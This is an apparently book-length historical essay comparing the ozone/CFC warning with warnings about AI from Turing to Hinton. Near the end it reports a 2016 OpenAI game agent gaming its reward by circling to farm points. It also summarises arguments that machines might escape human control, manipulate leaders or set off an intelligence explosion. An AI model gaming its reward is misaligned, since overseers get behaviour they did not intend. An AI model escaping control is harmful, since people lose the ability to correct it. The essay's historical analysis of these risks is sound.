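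Congress had voted in March, before Johnston's paper appeared, to end funding for the aircraft, mainly because of cost and noise. The dispute over the paper led the Department of Transportation to spend about $20 million on a three-year study of the stratosphere. An Academy panel also sided with Johnston, according to the headline of Science News' *SST and the Ozone Layer* (1972).

In *The Bias of Science*, Brian Martin, who later investigated the nuclear winter dispute, argued that Johnston's paper and a reassuring one by Goldsmith and colleagues both rested on assumptions that favoured their conclusions. Goldsmith's group had looked for ozone loss from nuclear tests and found none. Martin also pointed out that models of the time could approximate only a few features of the ozone layer. Later history supports his caution. In the late 1970s, new measurements of reaction rates led some modellers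 to conclude that supersonic aircraft would slightly increase ozone, but after further measurements the models again predicted a loss.

### From spray cans to the stratosphere

Molina and Rowland began by asking where CFCs go. The British scientist James Lovelock had measured one of them, CFC-11, in the air over the Atlantic, and the atmosphere seemed to contain about as much of it as industry had ever made. Lovelock considered the gas useful for tracing winds and wrote in 1973 that it posed "no conceivable hazard".

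Rowland, a professor at the University of California, Irvine, specialised in the chemistry of radioactive atoms. Molina had recently finished a doctorate on chemical lasers. Neither had worked on the stratosphere, but their question was about how molecules break apart, which both understood well.

CFCs don't burn, dissolve in rain or react with the chemicals that clean the lower atmosphere. This made them safe in kitchens, but it also meant that nothing near the ground would remove them. Visible light doesn't break them either. They drift upwards over many years until, above about 25 kilometres, they meet short-wave ultraviolet light that the ozone below would have blocked. The light knocks a chlorine atom (Cl) off the molecule, and the atom attacks ozone (O₃) in two steps:

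Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first step chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂). In the second a loose oxygen atom frees the chlorine again. Adding the two steps and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves

O₃ + O → 2 O₂

The cycle leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can destroy more ozone. It stops only when it ends up in a more stable compound and eventually sinks to the lower atmosphere, where rain removes it. If the chance of this is one in 100,000 on each turn of the cycle, a typical figure, a chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules on average. A molecule of CFC-11 carries three chlorine atoms, so at that rate one gram of the gas could eventually destroy about 100 kilograms of ozone.

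Sunlight also constantly makes new ozone, so chlorine shifts the balance between production and destruction instead of simply using the ozone up. To calculate how far, chemists needed the rates of dozens of other reactions, many of which nobody had measured well.

At the end of 1973 Molina and Rowland, the two newcomers, took their result to Johnston, who told them that Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had already worked out the chlorine cycle while studying exhaust from the planned space shuttle. But Molina and Rowland had found a much larger source of chlorine. They had also consulted a specialist who could have told them they were wrong, as Levy and Varley ask of a justified trespasser.

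Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland wrote in Nature that the atmosphere could absorb only a limited amount of chlorine and that the consequences might be important. In September 1974, they held a press conference at a meeting of the American Chemical Society and called for an end to CFC releases. Other scientists had had the paper for more than two months before the publicity began, whereas Sagan's Parade article appeared before the scientific paper on nuclear winter.

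### A forecast that kept moving

The National Academy of Sciences published four estimates of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if industry kept releasing CFCs at roughly the 1970s rate.

| Academy report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7%, with a range of 2 to 20% |
| 1979 | About 16% |
| 1982 | 5 to 9% |
| 1984 | 2 to 4% |

Most of the changes came from laboratory measurements of reaction rates. Shortly before the 1976 report, Rowland and Molina themselves found that chlorine nitrate, a compound that holds chlorine in a harmless form, lasted longer than chemists had assumed. Their result lowered the estimate, and the committee delayed the report to recalculate.

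In 1977 other chemists found that one reaction between hydrogen and nitrogen compounds was much faster than in the models. The faster reaction meant more hydroxyl, a reactive fragment that frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride, the main compound that stores it. The predicted ozone loss more than doubled. It fell again when later measurements showed that hydroxyl disappears faster in the lower stratosphere than chemists had thought.

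Every later estimate in the table lies within the range of 2 to 20 per cent that the Academy gave in 1976. Newspaper readers who remembered only the figure of 7 per cent, and not the range, had reason to feel misled in 1979 and again in 1984, when the scientists seemed to have changed their minds.

The press also gave conflicting accounts of the policy advice. In 1976 the Academy said that some regulation would almost certainly become necessary, but recommended waiting up to two years for better data. The New York Times reported that scientists backed new curbs on aerosols, while the Washington Post reported that they opposed a ban.

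Industry used the uncertainty to argue for delay. In 1975 DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making the compounds if reputable evidence showed they endangered health. Manufacturers also paid for research, some of it useful, and promoted Richard Scorer, a British scientist who toured the United States dismissing the theory. After 1980, as the predicted ozone loss fell and the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules, DuPont largely stopped looking for substitutes.

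The long lifetime of CFCs seriously weakened the case for delay. CFC-12, another common type, has a lifetime of about a century, so some 60 per cent of any amount released is still in the air 50 years later. If governments waited until ozone loss was obvious, they would have to live with it for decades, because nobody could take back the CFCs already released. Berg and his colleagues, by contrast, could pause their experiments and resume them when the evidence improved.

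### What advocacy cost Rowland

Rowland spent much of the next decade testifying and giving interviews. He thought that a science able to make predictions was of little use if scientists only waited for them to come true. His call for a ban took him from chemistry into policy, and he faced some of the hostility that Sagan later met. The trade magazine *Aerosol Age* speculated that he was an agent of the KGB, the Soviet security service. For about ten years, chemistry departments, some with close ties to industry, invited him to lecture far less often.

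The damage to Rowland's reputation was limited. The National Academy of Sciences elected him a member in 1978, in the middle of the dispute, though it later rejected Sagan. Rowland may have fared better partly because he kept publishing measurements, including some that weakened his own case. He was also much less famous than Sagan, so people were less likely to judge the theory by what they thought of him.

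### The first controls

The United States banned CFCs as propellants in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had observed CFCs depleting the ozone layer. The ban is usually described as a decision on theory alone, which is nearly right, though scientists had already confirmed important parts of the mechanism by detecting both CFCs and chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere.

The ban was also easy to accept. Manufacturers could use hydrocarbon gases, which were cheaper, or switch to pump sprays and roll-on sticks. Many Americans had already stopped buying aerosols after hearing the warning, and in 1975 the company S. C. Johnson had said it would stop using CFC propellants. Canada and some Scandinavian countries passed bans too, but most of Europe did not. The use of CFCs in refrigerators, foam and electronics kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was back near its earlier peak.

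In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to cooperate on research and exchange information but did not limit any chemical. The convention grew out of the older warning and several years of negotiation. It can't have been a response to the report of the Antarctic ozone hole, which appeared in May.

### The hole nobody had forecast

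Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey had found the hole with an instrument on the ground at Halley Bay, where the Survey had measured ozone since 1957. October values had fallen from about 300 Dobson units, the standard measure of how much ozone lies overhead, to about 200. A NASA satellite had also recorded low values. Its software flagged them as suspect but did not throw them away, contrary to a popular story, and the satellite scientists were still checking them when the British paper came out.

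The models had predicted a loss of a few per cent over about a century, mostly around 40 kilometres up. The loss in the hole was far greater, had developed in about a decade, and was mainly between 12 and 22 kilometres up. The cycle that Molina and Rowland described hardly works at that height, because its second step needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce there. Most of the chlorine there should also have been in hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), which do not attack ozone.

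The models lacked clouds. Antarctica has no sunlight in midwinter, and a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex isolates the air above it. Below about −78 °C thin clouds of ice and frozen acid form, although the stratosphere is normally too dry for clouds. In 1986 Susan Solomon of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), with Rowland among her co-authors, proposed that the two storage compounds react on the surface of the cloud particles:

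HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

Chlorine gas (Cl₂) builds up in the dark, and spring sunlight splits it into atoms that attack ozone. The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particles, and some of these sink, removing nitrogen that would otherwise bind the chlorine again.

Luisa and Mario Molina supplied the other missing piece in 1987. When there is a lot of chlorine monoxide, two molecules of it can join together, and sunlight then breaks the pair apart and frees the chlorine. This needs no loose oxygen atoms. The overall result is

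2 O₃ → 3 O₂

The reaction requires two molecules of chlorine monoxide to meet, so its rate rises with the square of the amount present. Doubling the amount makes the reaction four times as fast, which helps explain why a steady increase in CFCs produced such a sudden loss of ozone.

Other explanations for the hole were still possible in 1986. Some scientists thought that changing winds had brought up air with little ozone, and others blamed nitrogen compounds produced by high solar activity. Each theory predicted different chemicals inside the hole, so researchers went to measure them. Solomon led an expedition to Antarctica that year, and the next year NASA flew a converted spy plane into the hole from southern Chile. On 16 September 1987 its instruments recorded chlorine monoxide rising sharply as the plane entered the hole, while ozone fell by more than half. The two curves nearly mirrored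 each other, even in their small fluctuations. Neither winds nor nitrogen compounds could easily have produced that pattern.

The warning had therefore identified the right cause but failed to predict where and how it would do the most harm. The worldwide estimates were also too low. By the early 1990s, average global ozone was about 5 per cent below its earlier level, already more than the eventual loss the Academy had predicted in 1984. Particles from the eruption of Mount Pinatubo had contributed to the decline by speeding up the chlorine reactions.

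### The treaty and the proof

On the day of that flight, two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and gave developing countries ten more years. The scientists announced their results two weeks later, so governments had agreed to the first cuts knowing about the hole but not its cause.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* that the delegates had deliberately left the Antarctic ozone hole out of the discussions because nobody could yet explain it. They relied on the global models instead. President Reagan's economic advisers had also calculated that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls. Benedick was well placed to know, but he had an interest in presenting the treaty as a triumph of foresight. Even if delegates left the hole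 out of their calculations, it could still have made them more worried.

The stronger measures owed more to the observations. In March 1988 a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone was declining over the populated northern latitudes too. Earlier that month DuPont had rejected a request from three senators to stop producing CFCs, but within days of the report it announced that it would phase them out. The original treaty, which required a 50 per cent cut, would only have slowed the build-up of chlorine. In 1990 governments replaced the cut with a complete phase-out and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. In 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

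The argument continued in politics after most scientists considered it over. At a congressional subcommittee hearing in September 1995, S. Fred Singer, the critic of nuclear winter, questioned the case for the phase-out. A few weeks later Crutzen, Molina and Rowland won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

### The world without the treaty

A warning is hard to judge once people have acted on it, but for the ozone layer scientists can measure the mechanism and calculate what would have happened otherwise. In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world in which emissions of CFCs and similar gases grew by 3 per cent a year, doubling about every 23 years. That world lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065, compared with 1980. By 2065, the summer sun in a city such as Washington would burn fair skin in about five minutes.

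The simulation is a good estimate of what the chemicals could do, but it unrealistically assumes that governments, companies and consumers would have ignored the damage for decades. A more realistic alternative is a treaty signed some years later, after more damage. The simulation therefore gives an upper limit on what the Montreal Protocol achieved.

### How far the ozone layer has recovered

At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the UN's Ozone Secretariat said that countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The gases already in the atmosphere are disappearing slowly. According to the World Meteorological Organization's statement *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, their levels in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen since about 2000 by about a third of the way back to what they were before the ozone hole appeared.

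Temperature, winds, wildfire smoke, volcanic eruptions and the solar cycle all affect the ozone hole, as *Potential drivers of the recent large Antarctic ozone holes* explains, so the recovery is difficult to see in a single year. WMO (2026) reported in its September bulletin that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst it was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The next hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, averaging 25 million square kilometres during the peak season. NOAA (2026) attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, and Newman estimated that it would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000.

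In a study published in Nature in 2025, Peidong Wang, Solomon and their colleagues dealt with this problem by looking for a pattern instead of a single number. They used models to work out how ozone should recover at each height and in each month if falling levels of ozone-depleting substances were responsible, then compared this "fingerprint" with satellite measurements and simulations of natural variation. By 2018 the match was strong enough for them to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the reduction in these substances was the main cause of the Antarctic recovery. Earlier studies had found signs of healing but had established the cause much less firmly.

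The UN's 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if countries kept to their policies. The executive summary of the next edition is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

Two problems have tested those forecasts. From about 2013 scientists detected unexpected emissions of CFC-11, much of which came from illegal production in eastern China. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* found that the emissions had so far had little effect on ozone, but calculated that they would delay the hole's recovery by about two years if most of the gas had gone into foam, which would release it slowly. The emissions fell after researchers exposed them.

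The other problem is that the treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape, according to Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. The actual share is about 3.6 per cent, and use of these chemicals grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's report on the study, *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates the leaks could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, most likely by seven, until about 2073. That implies a date of 2066 without the leaks, much later than the UN's 2040 for the same latitudes. Because the two forecasts evidently define recovery differently, the length of the delay is more useful here than the final date.

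### The warning, the hole or the substitutes?

The aerosol ban came about almost entirely because of the warning. Nobody had observed any damage to the ozone layer, and the companies had no reason of their own to raise the subject. Cheap alternatives made the ban painless, but they had been available for years without replacing CFCs.

If Molina and Rowland had never written their paper, Farman's group would probably still have found the hole, since its measurements began long before anyone worried about CFCs. But chemists would have had much less idea what to look for. By 1985 they had spent a decade measuring chlorine reactions and had built instruments that could detect chlorine monoxide, and diplomats had just signed a convention to which they could add limits. This preparation is a large part of why a convincing explanation and a treaty came only about two years after the discovery.

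But the warning alone had not been enough to limit the other uses of CFCs. In 1986 the New Yorker quoted Rowland as expecting no action until there was more evidence of serious ozone loss. World CFC production was rising at the time, and the official forecasts of damage were at their lowest. Some limits might have followed anyway, because several governments wanted them before the hole appeared, but a complete phase-out by 1996 is hard to imagine without the hole.

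Cheap substitutes for CFCs were ready for spray cans but not for refrigerators and air conditioners, so they explain only part of the treaty's success. DuPont said in 1986 that it could supply new refrigerants in about five years if regulation created a market for them, since they would cost more than CFCs. The rules therefore helped to produce the substitutes. It also helped that a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and that the biggest could expect to sell the replacements. If they had faced losing their whole business, they would probably have resisted the same evidence for much longer.

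## Early AI warnings, 1951 to 2022

The early warnings about AI concerned machines that nobody had built, whereas chemists could already measure CFCs in the air when Molina and Rowland warned about them. Most of the early AI warnings came from people who worked on computers, and the most famous outsiders did not join them until 2014.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936, warned on BBC radio on 15 May 1951 that a thinking machine might be more intelligent than people, "and then where should we be?" He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote". In the talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he reasoned that a digital computer can imitate any other calculating machine, so if the brain is a machine of that sort, a large enough computer with the right program could imitate a brain. Turing thought it would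 probably have to be at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer, and he admitted that nobody knew how to write the program.

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC discussion programme, Alan Turing expected machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" soon after they began to think, and eventually to take control, because they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to one another.

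Turing was calm about the danger, but he seems to have meant his warning. Some scholars think he was joking. *Mocking AI Panic*, by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2015), and *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2018) both cite his remark that the pig or the rat might supersede us too. But Turing went on to explain that nobody worries about pigs and rats because they have lived beside us for so long without getting much cleverer, whereas "this new danger is much closer".

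Few people noticed. In *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, Jones (2004) reports that a talk on that station had an audience of about 90,000. Jones found only one review, whose writer thought it a misuse of words to say that a machine thinks.

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, described two ways a machine could do harm in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). If it acts faster than people can follow, they may realize too late that they should turn it off. It may also be given a badly chosen goal. The owner of a bottle factory who programs the machines for maximum output may go bankrupt with a stock of bottles he can't sell. A machine that learned nuclear strategy from war games might win under the scoring rules but destroy its own country, if those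 rules left out what the country wanted.

Wiener was firm about these mechanisms but gave no date. For master-level chess, he reported his friends' guess of 10 to 25 years but declined to make his own because he was not a chess expert. Ballantyne asks people to show this restraint outside their field. A program called Belle earned a master's rating in 1983, within the range Wiener's friends had guessed.

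Wiener had also cited a draughts program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. The programmer, Arthur Samuel of IBM, replied in Science that a machine has no will and produces only what people have put into it. Turing had already answered this argument in 1951, when he said that people can give a machine orders without knowing what the consequences will be.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, described the mechanism that later writers relied on most. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine that far surpassed people at every such task could design better machines, which could design better ones still. He called this an "intelligence explosion".

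Good began by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine soon, so warning was not his main purpose. He added that it would be the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers who quote Good often leave out this condition. Good had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that the outcome could be Utopia or "the extermination of the human race". By 1998 he suspected that he should have written "extinction" instead of "survival", because international competition would stop anyone from preventing a takeover.

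Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but that depends on how hard each improvement is. If every gain in ability makes possible a further gain half as large, the total is only twice the first gain. If every gain makes possible a slightly larger one, the total grows without limit. Good had no data to show which case was more realistic.

### The forecasts that failed

Meanwhile, the founders of AI were promising quick success. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important mathematical theorem. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT expected researchers to substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match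 in 1997, 29 years after Simon and Newell's deadline.

I. J. Good was also wrong about the timing. He thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. The page *I. J. Good* on SuperintelligenceRecord, a website that scores such predictions, lists this one as wrong.

These failures made later warnings easier to dismiss, because anyone who warned that machines would soon overtake people was assuming the rapid progress that experts had wrongly predicted several times. It was reasonable to doubt the next predicted date, but less reasonable to dismiss the danger itself. Turing and Wiener had not relied on a near date, and a 30-year delay would not make such machines easier to control.

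Even so, public opinion about AI swung widely. In *An Epochal Scientific, Technological, And Social—"Human"—Event*, the AI historian Pamela McCorduck (2015) recalled that, over more than fifty years, people had called AI impossible, a joke and a threat to the human race.

### The Lighthill report

The most influential attack on the optimists came from someone outside AI, James Lighthill, one of Britain's leading applied mathematicians. He was famous for his work on fluids and held the Lucasian chair at Cambridge before Stephen Hawking. In 1972 he reviewed AI for the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science. He spent two months on the review, consulted about 50 people, including Good and Minsky, and told readers that his was the view of "a lay person". The council published his survey with replies from specialists (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973,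 *Lighthill Report*).

Lighthill saw some respectable achievements in advanced automation, such as the analysis of chemical structures, and in the use of computers to model the brain. He called the work that was supposed to connect these two areas "building robots", and he included in it programs that played games or moved coloured blocks on a table. He found this work so disappointing that he doubted whether AI was a single field.

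His main technical argument was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has 10 options at every step, a problem with 10 steps has 10 billion possible solutions, and one with 20 steps has 10 billion times as many. A computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. Lighthill observed that programs avoided this explosion only when people had built in extensive knowledge of the particular problem, so he saw little hope for general methods. He judged handwriting recognition "completely out of reach" and the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted".

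Lighthill also reported that respected scientists had written to him in 1972 predicting machines more intelligent than people by 2000, and he suggested comparing such predictions with the record of earlier ones. This was good advice, but other parts of the survey were much weaker. For example, he speculated that men might build robots to make up for being unable to give birth, though he called the idea highly uncertain.

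John McCarthy, the Stanford researcher who had named AI, noted in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and referred to no specific papers. He mainly objected that Lighthill had left no place for studying problem-solving independently of any application or any brain, which McCarthy thought should be AI researchers' main work. But he admitted that the field had serious deficiencies. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist whose reply appeared with the survey, thought "AI" was a bad label for a mix of activities, and that the council should neither cut them off nor favour them.

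In June 1973 Lighthill debated McCarthy, Donald Michie of Edinburgh and the psychologist Richard Gregory at the Royal Institution in London, for BBC television. Lighthill called the general-purpose robot a mirage. Michie showed a film of Freddy, his group's robot, which could assemble a toy car from a heap of wooden parts. Freddy was an achievement, but it worked only with a few objects it had learned to recognise, so it did not refute Lighthill's claim about general-purpose robots.

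Writers disagree about how much damage Lighthill's report did. According to an overview published with the report, it caused "a massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders, which lasted almost a decade. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their standard textbook that the government ended support for AI at all but two universities, but according to the overview there were only two main groups in the first place, at Edinburgh and Sussex.

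The council may also have been looking for a reason to spend less. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the Edinburgh group wanted an expensive American computer and the council was worried about the cost. The historian Jon Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had steered Lighthill towards its concerns before he wrote, and that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. In the exchange *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, Lam defended the choice of Lighthill as normal British practice and called him an "inside-outsider". Lam also cited big cutbacks in the American AI industry in 1990, which no British report could have caused. Lighthill probably made the British cuts deeper, but disappointment with AI would have reduced the field's funding anyway.

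Lighthill was mostly right about the AI of 1973 but wrong about what was possible. By the late 1990s machines were reading handwritten cheques and addresses, and later systems learned from data much of the knowledge that people had once built in by hand. As an outsider, he could see that AI researchers had promised too much, but he predicted the field's progress no better than they did.

### Weizenbaum and Joy

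Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, worried mainly about what people would let machines do. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning users' statements into questions. It understood nothing, yet his secretary, who had watched him work on it, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum argued that people should not hand over work that needs human understanding, such as a judge's or a psychiatrist's, even if computers became able to do it. He also warned that organisations already depended on programs that nobody fully understood, and that speech recognition would help governments to eavesdrop. McCarthy called the book "moralistic and incoherent". Much of it was a moral argument, but others could check Weizenbaum's factual claims about users and organisations.

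Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology in his Wired article *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He was an eminent programmer but not a specialist in any of these fields. He feared that a robot, microbe or microscopic machine that can copy itself might spread out of control, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. Joy thought computers might be powerful enough for intelligent robots by about 2030, and he urged scientists to give up the most dangerous research. He used the phrase "the further perfection of extreme evil" to describe the power these technologies could give to malicious individuals, though Oxford University Press presents it as an example of exaggerated fears about computer intelligence.

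### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

In spring 2014, Hawking published an article about AI with Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain, a claim physicists are well qualified to make. They repeated Good's argument about self-improvement and suggested that machines might manipulate human leaders and develop weapons people could not understand. They gave no date or probability.

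The most quoted sentence was that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history but "might also be the last". The Independent's version continues "unless we learn how to avoid the risks", but Proudfoot and Oxford University Press both quote the sentence without that condition. The Independent's headline named only Hawking, so readers could easily miss that one of his co-authors had co-written the standard textbook on AI.

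In 2014, Elon Musk called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" after reading *Superintelligence*, a book published that year by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Hawking told the BBC in December 2014 that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", and in January 2015 Bill Gates said he agreed with Musk.

Many AI researchers objected that the people giving these warnings did not know the field. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said in 2017 that those who called AI an existential threat tended not to work on AI themselves. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, mentioned his 20 years as a researcher in *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014) and argued that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with autonomy, because an intelligent machine need not have goals of its own. In *No Need to Panic* (2015), the Sheffield professor Tony Prescott thought dangerous AI was far off.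 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, gave the most famous reply in March 2015, when he said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars.

The complaint that those giving the warnings lacked expertise in AI was fair to Hawking and Musk but not to Russell. It also assumed that people who build AI can forecast it decades ahead, and Simon's forecasting record is a reason to doubt that. Etzioni was right that a machine can be intelligent without having a will, but the danger Wiener described required only that its owners give it a badly chosen goal.

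Ng's comparison assumed that people could safely wait until the danger was near before starting on a remedy. Russell answered that AI research was more like a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there. The right time to start depends on whether building a dangerous machine takes longer than learning to control one, which nobody knew in 2015.

Some reassurances were at least as confident as the warnings, and some also came from outsiders. The philosopher Luciano Floridi called true AI "utterly implausible" in *Should we be afraid of AI?*. In the Financial Times article *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, he described a 2015 contest in which a judge told a program that a car could not fit in a parking space because it was too small, and asked what was too small. The program replied that it was not a walking encyclopaedia. Ordinary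 chatbots now answer such questions easily. In January 2018 Oxford University Press said the time to plan for dystopia or utopia was "far off, if it ever comes at all". OpenAI published its first GPT language model five months later.

### The open letter and the Asilomar principles

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group co-founded by Tegmark, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Hawking and Musk signed it, as did many leading AI researchers, including the founders of Google's laboratory DeepMind and Yann LeCun of Facebook. They could agree on it partly because it called for research and did not mention extinction. In *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI*, a journalist who posted as malachiorion (2015) complained that the press had misread the institute's letter as a message of doom.

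The same month, Musk gave the institute $10 million. By July it had chosen 37 projects to share about $7 million, including $1.5 million for an AI policy research centre under Bostrom. This funding is the clearest effect of the early warnings, because Musk gave it out of concern about the danger. It was small compared with what companies were spending to make AI more capable.

Partly because of those fears, Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015. They did not trust Google to develop AI safely, and Altman had written in February that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI's success later intensified the competition that Good had come to fear.

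In January 2017 the institute brought more than 100 researchers and others to Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975. The participants adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of them. The principles included cooperation among developers to avoid cutting corners on safety, and strict controls on systems that improve themselves. The participants could not agree on how capable AI would become, so they advised against strong assumptions about its upper limits.

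Unlike the biologists, the AI researchers did not pause their research, and no major funder required grant recipients to follow their principles. California's legislature endorsed the principles in a 2018 resolution that had no legal force. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons released a film about killer drones in November 2017, but the UN did not agree to a ban, and Oxford University Press could name only San Mateo County in California as taking the idea seriously. At the end of 2022, no country had a binding law aimed at keeping advanced AI under human control.

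### How the claims have fared

| Claim | Result by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Turing: by about 2000 it will be very hard to tell a machine's typed answers from a person's | Came true about 25 years late |
| Wiener: fast machines will do damage before people can stop them | Borne out on a limited scale |
| Wiener: machines will pursue badly stated goals | Borne out on a limited scale |
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine will probably exist by 2000 | Wrong |
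| Good: such a machine will set off an intelligence explosion | Untested |
| Weizenbaum: people will see understanding in programs and rely on them too much | Borne out |
| Joy: self-replicating machines may spread out of control | Has not happened |
| Hawking and colleagues: AI might end human history | Untested |

In a 2025 experiment, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. The participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time. This result came later than Turing had estimated in 1951, but sooner than the minimum of 100 years he gave in 1952.

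There is direct evidence for Wiener's mechanisms. In August 2012 faulty trading software lost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes, before the staff could work out what was wrong. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which scored more points than finishing the race. People could switch off and repair both systems. The cases confirm the kind of failure Wiener described, but they provide little evidence about whether it could destroy a country.

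Many people since Weizenbaum's secretary have treated a chatbot as if it were a person. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Governments have also relied on programs where they needed human judgement. From 2015 Australia used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to claim money from welfare recipients, and wrongly pursued more than 400,000 people.

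Good's argument is harder to judge. AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, so the loop he described has begun, but people still direct it and nobody has shown that it will lead to an intelligence explosion. The last step in Hawking and his co-authors' argument, that machines might permanently escape human control, is also untested. The missed dates suggest that the early forecasters judged timing poorly, but the lack of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence against their warnings, because the machines they feared do not exist yet.

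## AI warnings since 2023

When Hawking and Musk warned about AI in 2014, researchers could answer that neither of them worked in the field. They could not give that answer in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both said they had come to fear the technology. Hinton and Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. LeCun thought they were wrong, so anyone who wanted to defer to the experts had to choose between them.

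### From a pause to a prohibition

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the request did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market. In the first week Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies. Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed, and the total eventually reached 31,810, according to the institute's *FLI Open Letters*.

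No leading laboratory paused training after the pause letter. Musk, who signed it, had registered his own AI company, xAI, less than two weeks before it came out. Biologists observed Berg's moratorium in 1974 partly because the people asking for it were giving up their own experiments, but most people who signed the pause letter had no large model to stop training.

Hinton did not sign it. On 1 May he told the New York Times that he had left Google, after ten years there, so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering how it affected the company. He no longer believed, as he long had, that machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. His main reason was technical and came from his own field. A neural network stores what it learns as a set of numbers, so thousands of identical copies can learn from different data and then pool their numbers. People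 can share knowledge only slowly, through language. Hinton concluded that digital networks might be a better kind of intelligence than brains.

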